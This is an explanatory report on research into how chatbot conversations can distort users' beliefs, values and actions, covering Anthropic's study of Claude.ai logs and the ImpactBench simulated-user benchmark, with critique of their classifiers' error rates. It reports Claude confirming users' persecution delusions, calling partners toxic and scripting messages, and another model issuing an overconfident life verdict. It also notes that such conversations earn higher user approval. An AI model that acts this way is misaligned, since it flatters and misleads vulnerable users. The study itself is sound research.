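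The combined file would hold people's private thoughts beside their psychiatric diagnoses. Removing names would not make it safe, because a few details from a conversation can identify someone. The researchers could reduce the risk by keeping only daily totals, such as minutes of use and the number of flagged messages, and by not publishing results for very small groups. Knowing that their conversations are linked to their diagnoses might also stop some people from asking for help. People with paranoid delusions are probably among the least likely to consent, so even a very large study could underestimate the harm to them.

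## Loss of independent judgement: what Claude conversation logs can show

No register lists people who have let a chatbot make up their minds for them, whereas health registers can show whether chatbot users become ill. A woman who leaves her partner because a chatbot called him manipulative may never find out whether he was, or what she would have decided on her own. The best record of how she reached her decision is the conversation, which the developer holds.

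In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million of these records for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. The conversations took place on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The study calls the harm situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic (not true to what they really value), or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves the person further in any of these directions.

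Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A conversation with an AI assistant could convince this person that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Even if they know the facts, the conversation could lead them, without their noticing, to put economic needs above a forest they care about. Or they could understand and value the forest but, short of time, submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their position.

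Losing a skill does not automatically meet the definition, and neither does deferring to someone. People who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may still act on their values as well as ever, and patients often have good reason to defer to doctors. These exclusions make the definition more precise than a general worry about dependence, but also harder to apply, because the user's values are rarely clear from a transcript.

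The study therefore mainly measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to the harm. By this standard, even a good doctor has disempowerment potential, because patients depend on the doctor for treatment and for understanding their illness.

### How Claude rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations in place of the researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.4% of the original set. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also wrote short descriptions of what had happened, and software grouped similar ones for the researchers to study.

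The table gives examples from the scale, with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for distorted | Mild example | Severe example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
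| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates correspond to about 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations in the sample. In some of them, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it told users that their partners were toxic, or wrote romantic messages for them and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this kind of help and rarely pushed back.

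Most of the risk was in conversations about personal topics. Claude rated the potential for at least one kind of distortion as moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same, so developers should report rates by topic.

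Disempowerment potential also rose with the user's vulnerability, which Claude rated as severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. But the same model gave both ratings after reading the same transcript, so some of the link could come from a tendency to rate emotional conversations highly on every scale.

### How rare events strain a classifier

To validate Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on seven scales, which covered the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors such as vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as this person in 74.3% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96.3%.

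The 96.3% agreement within one level is less reassuring than it looks. The scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level whenever the human rating was not "severe". Confusing moderate with severe also counts as agreement, and moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe. If Opus had wrongly rated one in ten of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about 600 of the 1,150 severe flags.

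A given false-positive rate would distort these figures even more than the count of Grok's sexualised images of children, because severe ratings are rarer. As long as true cases are rare,

false share of flags ≈ false-positive rate ÷ observed rate

If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for beliefs to 1 in every 2,000 conversations, 65% of the flags would be false (1,300 ÷ 2,000), and the true rate would be about 1 in 3,700 instead of 1 in 1,300. The table shows the share of false flags for several error rates.

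| False-positive rate | Beliefs (1 in 1,300) | Value judgements (1 in 2,100) | Actions (1 in 6,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 7% | 11% | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 21% | 60% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 65% | Impossible | Impossible |

The last two cells are impossible because an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce more flags than Opus gave. The observed rates therefore set an upper limit on the error rate, but that limit is high.

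The published validation does not include a false-positive rate for severe ratings, and 50 conversations are too few to estimate one usefully. Even if none of the 50 were falsely rated severe, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. Haiku had already removed most conversations, so wrongly rating only about 1 in 150 of those that reached Opus as severe would be enough to produce an overall rate of 1 in 2,000.

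Both models misclassified some conversations. Opus was looking for users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call *them* "Master". In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe distortion potential. Correcting for that would raise the rates by only about 13%, while correcting for false positives could lower them by much more. Sharma and colleagues say that the method does not give high-precision estimates.

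A better check would be to have people read a random sample of 200 conversations flagged as severe for beliefs, which would estimate the share of false flags to within about 7 percentage points. Anthropic could do this with users who agree to let researchers read their conversations, although these users may differ from those who refuse.

False positives can also make a change look smaller than it is. If the false positive rate stayed at 1 in 2,000 while the observed rate rose from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 1,000, the observed rate would have risen by 30% but the true rate by about 86%.

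### Signs that someone acted on the advice

The researchers also looked for "actualised disempowerment", meaning signs that a user had adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted. Claude found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%. That is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and one in fifty for actions. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

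Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. That is plausible, but false positives could outnumber the missed cases. The researchers had refined these classifiers on only a handful of genuine examples and had found none for value judgements.

Regret also has to be compared with a baseline, because people regret messages they wrote themselves too. A friend or strangers on a forum might also have called the partner toxic, and someone with no advice might have sent something worse. The logs don't show what would have happened without Claude, so they can't answer the counterfactual question of whether it made people's decisions worse.

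A trial could supply the comparison. Researchers would recruit people facing a real decision, such as whether to accept a job in another city, and record what they believed about the options and what mattered most to them. They would then randomly assign each person to discuss the decision with Claude, talk to a friend, use a search engine or decide alone. Afterwards they could test whether people's factual beliefs had become more accurate and whether their choices matched their stated priorities. Good advice can change what someone cares about, so a mismatch would not prove harm, and researchers would need to ask months later whether people still stood by the decision and their reasons for it.

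### Higher approval and a rising trend

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Among over 500,000 conversations with such feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had higher approval than average for all three kinds of distortion. Training models to maximise approval could therefore make such conversations more likely.

Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or advice. Anthropic presents this as a gap between how people see such conversations at the time and afterwards. But expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these cases, so the low approval partly reflects how the cases were selected. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high approval, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

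The feedback can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. To approach that question, Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each, and a preference model, which scores answers during training, picked the one it scored highest. Choosing from more answers changed the share of disempowering ones little, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor discouraged it.

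The researchers used the same feedback data to study change over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to fully explain it.

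A change in who gives feedback, and why, could produce the same trend. Suppose users give feedback on 1,000 conversations in one month. Fifty of these conversations have disempowerment potential, and 400 drew complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 150 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7%. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't be the only cause, but a change in the people giving feedback could be.

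Anthropic could avoid this problem by rating a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keeping only the totals after it deletes the transcripts. It would have to keep the same classifier, or have each new version rate some of the same conversations as the old one, to avoid mistaking a change in the classifier for a change in users.

### Simulated users instead of real ones

Researchers can also test models on invented conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 metrics, each describing a helpful or harmful behaviour. Each metric had three scenarios, with a teenage and an adult version of each, for a total of 48,540 conversations across the ten models. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

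| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

In one conversation, the simulated user was choosing between a secure but dull job and a better one far from family. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied "Turn down this offer". When challenged, it admitted that it had been too certain. A test of only the first or last reply would have missed the overconfident answer in between.

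The models behaved harmfully in 47% of these tests, but severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in only 1 in 1,300 real conversations. The two results are compatible because the simulated user in the tests was told to provoke a failure. Internal reviewers judged that it applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that their failure rates are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

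Simulation allows a fair comparison between models because every model is tested on the same scenarios, whereas logs from different companies could differ just because different people use each chatbot. The share of harmful behaviours avoided in the simulations ranged from 30% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Failures are also so common in the simulations that an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would hardly matter.

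The judge's actual error rate is probably far higher than that. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of outside experts in 83.3% of the conversations used for this check. The comparison appears to rest on only 36 conversations, nine for each of four metrics, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 92%. The experts also often disagreed with each other. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time on those four metrics, and they agreed least about whether a model was helping someone learn step by step. The models also scored worst on learning, so part of that poor result may depend on a disputed standard.

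Three other features call for caution:

- GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the ten models it judged, and it came second to its sibling Terra on avoiding harm. A judge from another company could check for favouritism.
- No model passed a single test on seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the scoring before blaming the models.
- A model fails some learning metrics by doing the work for the user. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, that is disempowering only if the user needs the lost skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

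A developer could combine the two methods, using logs to count how often users ask a chatbot to settle a personal decision and simulations to estimate how often the chatbot complies. If 2% of conversations contained such a request and the chatbot gave a verdict in 40% of those, it would give a verdict in 0.8% of all conversations. The developer should check this estimate against a sample of real conversations, because simulations can be far off, as the replays before the basic income trial were.

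### Harm that builds up between conversations

Neither a six-turn simulation nor a log study that treats each conversation separately can show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day for a year. Sharma and colleagues argue that small instances of disempowerment can compound, because decisions based on distorted beliefs or borrowed values shape the situations a person faces next. A classifier might rate each answer as harmless while the person gradually stops forming a view before asking.

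A rate per conversation doesn't measure how many people are at risk. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week, or 1,040 a year. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, each person would average 0.8 conversations a year with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If these were spread at random, about 55% of people would have at least one during the year. If they were concentrated in 1% of people, each of those people would have 80. The two cases call for different safeguards, and only records that follow the same user can distinguish them. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

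Effects on users also need to be measured repeatedly. Suppose daily use shifts some measure of independent judgement by 0.01 standard deviations a week. A one-week trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the shifts kept adding up for 50 weeks, they would total 0.5 standard deviations, and a trial of that length would need only about 63 people per group. Measuring several times during the trial would show whether the effect was growing, levelling off or fading.

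*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The order of events supports a causal interpretation, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so confounding could explain the link. People who used chatbots more intensely at the first survey were also considerably more likely to still be using them at the second, so a follow-up that reached only current users would overrepresent heavy users.

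### Linking conversations to later surveys

Researchers could find out what happened after a flagged conversation by linking logs to surveys. Suppose 10,000 consenting users each have 20 conversations a week for four weeks. At the rates in the Claude study, their 800,000 conversations would include about 615 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 3,300 with moderate potential. A month later, researchers could ask the users in those flagged conversations what they had decided and whether they stood by it, and ask the same questions of users who had discussed similar subjects without being flagged.

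The people with flagged conversations would probably have been more vulnerable to begin with, so this comparison alone could not show that the chatbot was responsible. The developer could test this by having the chatbot ask a random half of users what matters to them before advising on a personal decision, as in the holdouts described for mental health. If those users later regretted fewer decisions than the other users, the developer would have evidence about an outcome as well as the style of an answer.

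No developer appears to have published a study that links conversation logs to later surveys on independent judgement. OpenAI has come closest, in a 28-day trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Phang and colleagues analysed participants' conversations and surveyed the same people about loneliness and dependence, but not about the accuracy of their beliefs or the quality of their decisions.

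The privacy terms for Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that interviews people about AI, allow Anthropic to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. If someone takes part in several studies, Anthropic may also analyse their answers together. The aggregated summaries could show whether people who often seek advice report more regret, but probably not whether the regret followed a particular conversation.

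In the pilot mentioned earlier, Anthropic let outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, so it could compare the two periods. But Anthropic drew a separate sample for each project and included only consumer accounts, which leaves out people who use Claude through an employer. Repeating the same analysis on a new sample every few months would track how common a behaviour is, but not how any one person changes.

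A linked survey would also need to test users' beliefs directly. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, so asking whether Claude had helped would miss the harm. Researchers could instead ask about facts they can check, such as the evidence for a medical treatment the user had discussed. They could not check a user's belief about what a partner secretly feels, and other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs in the Claude study.
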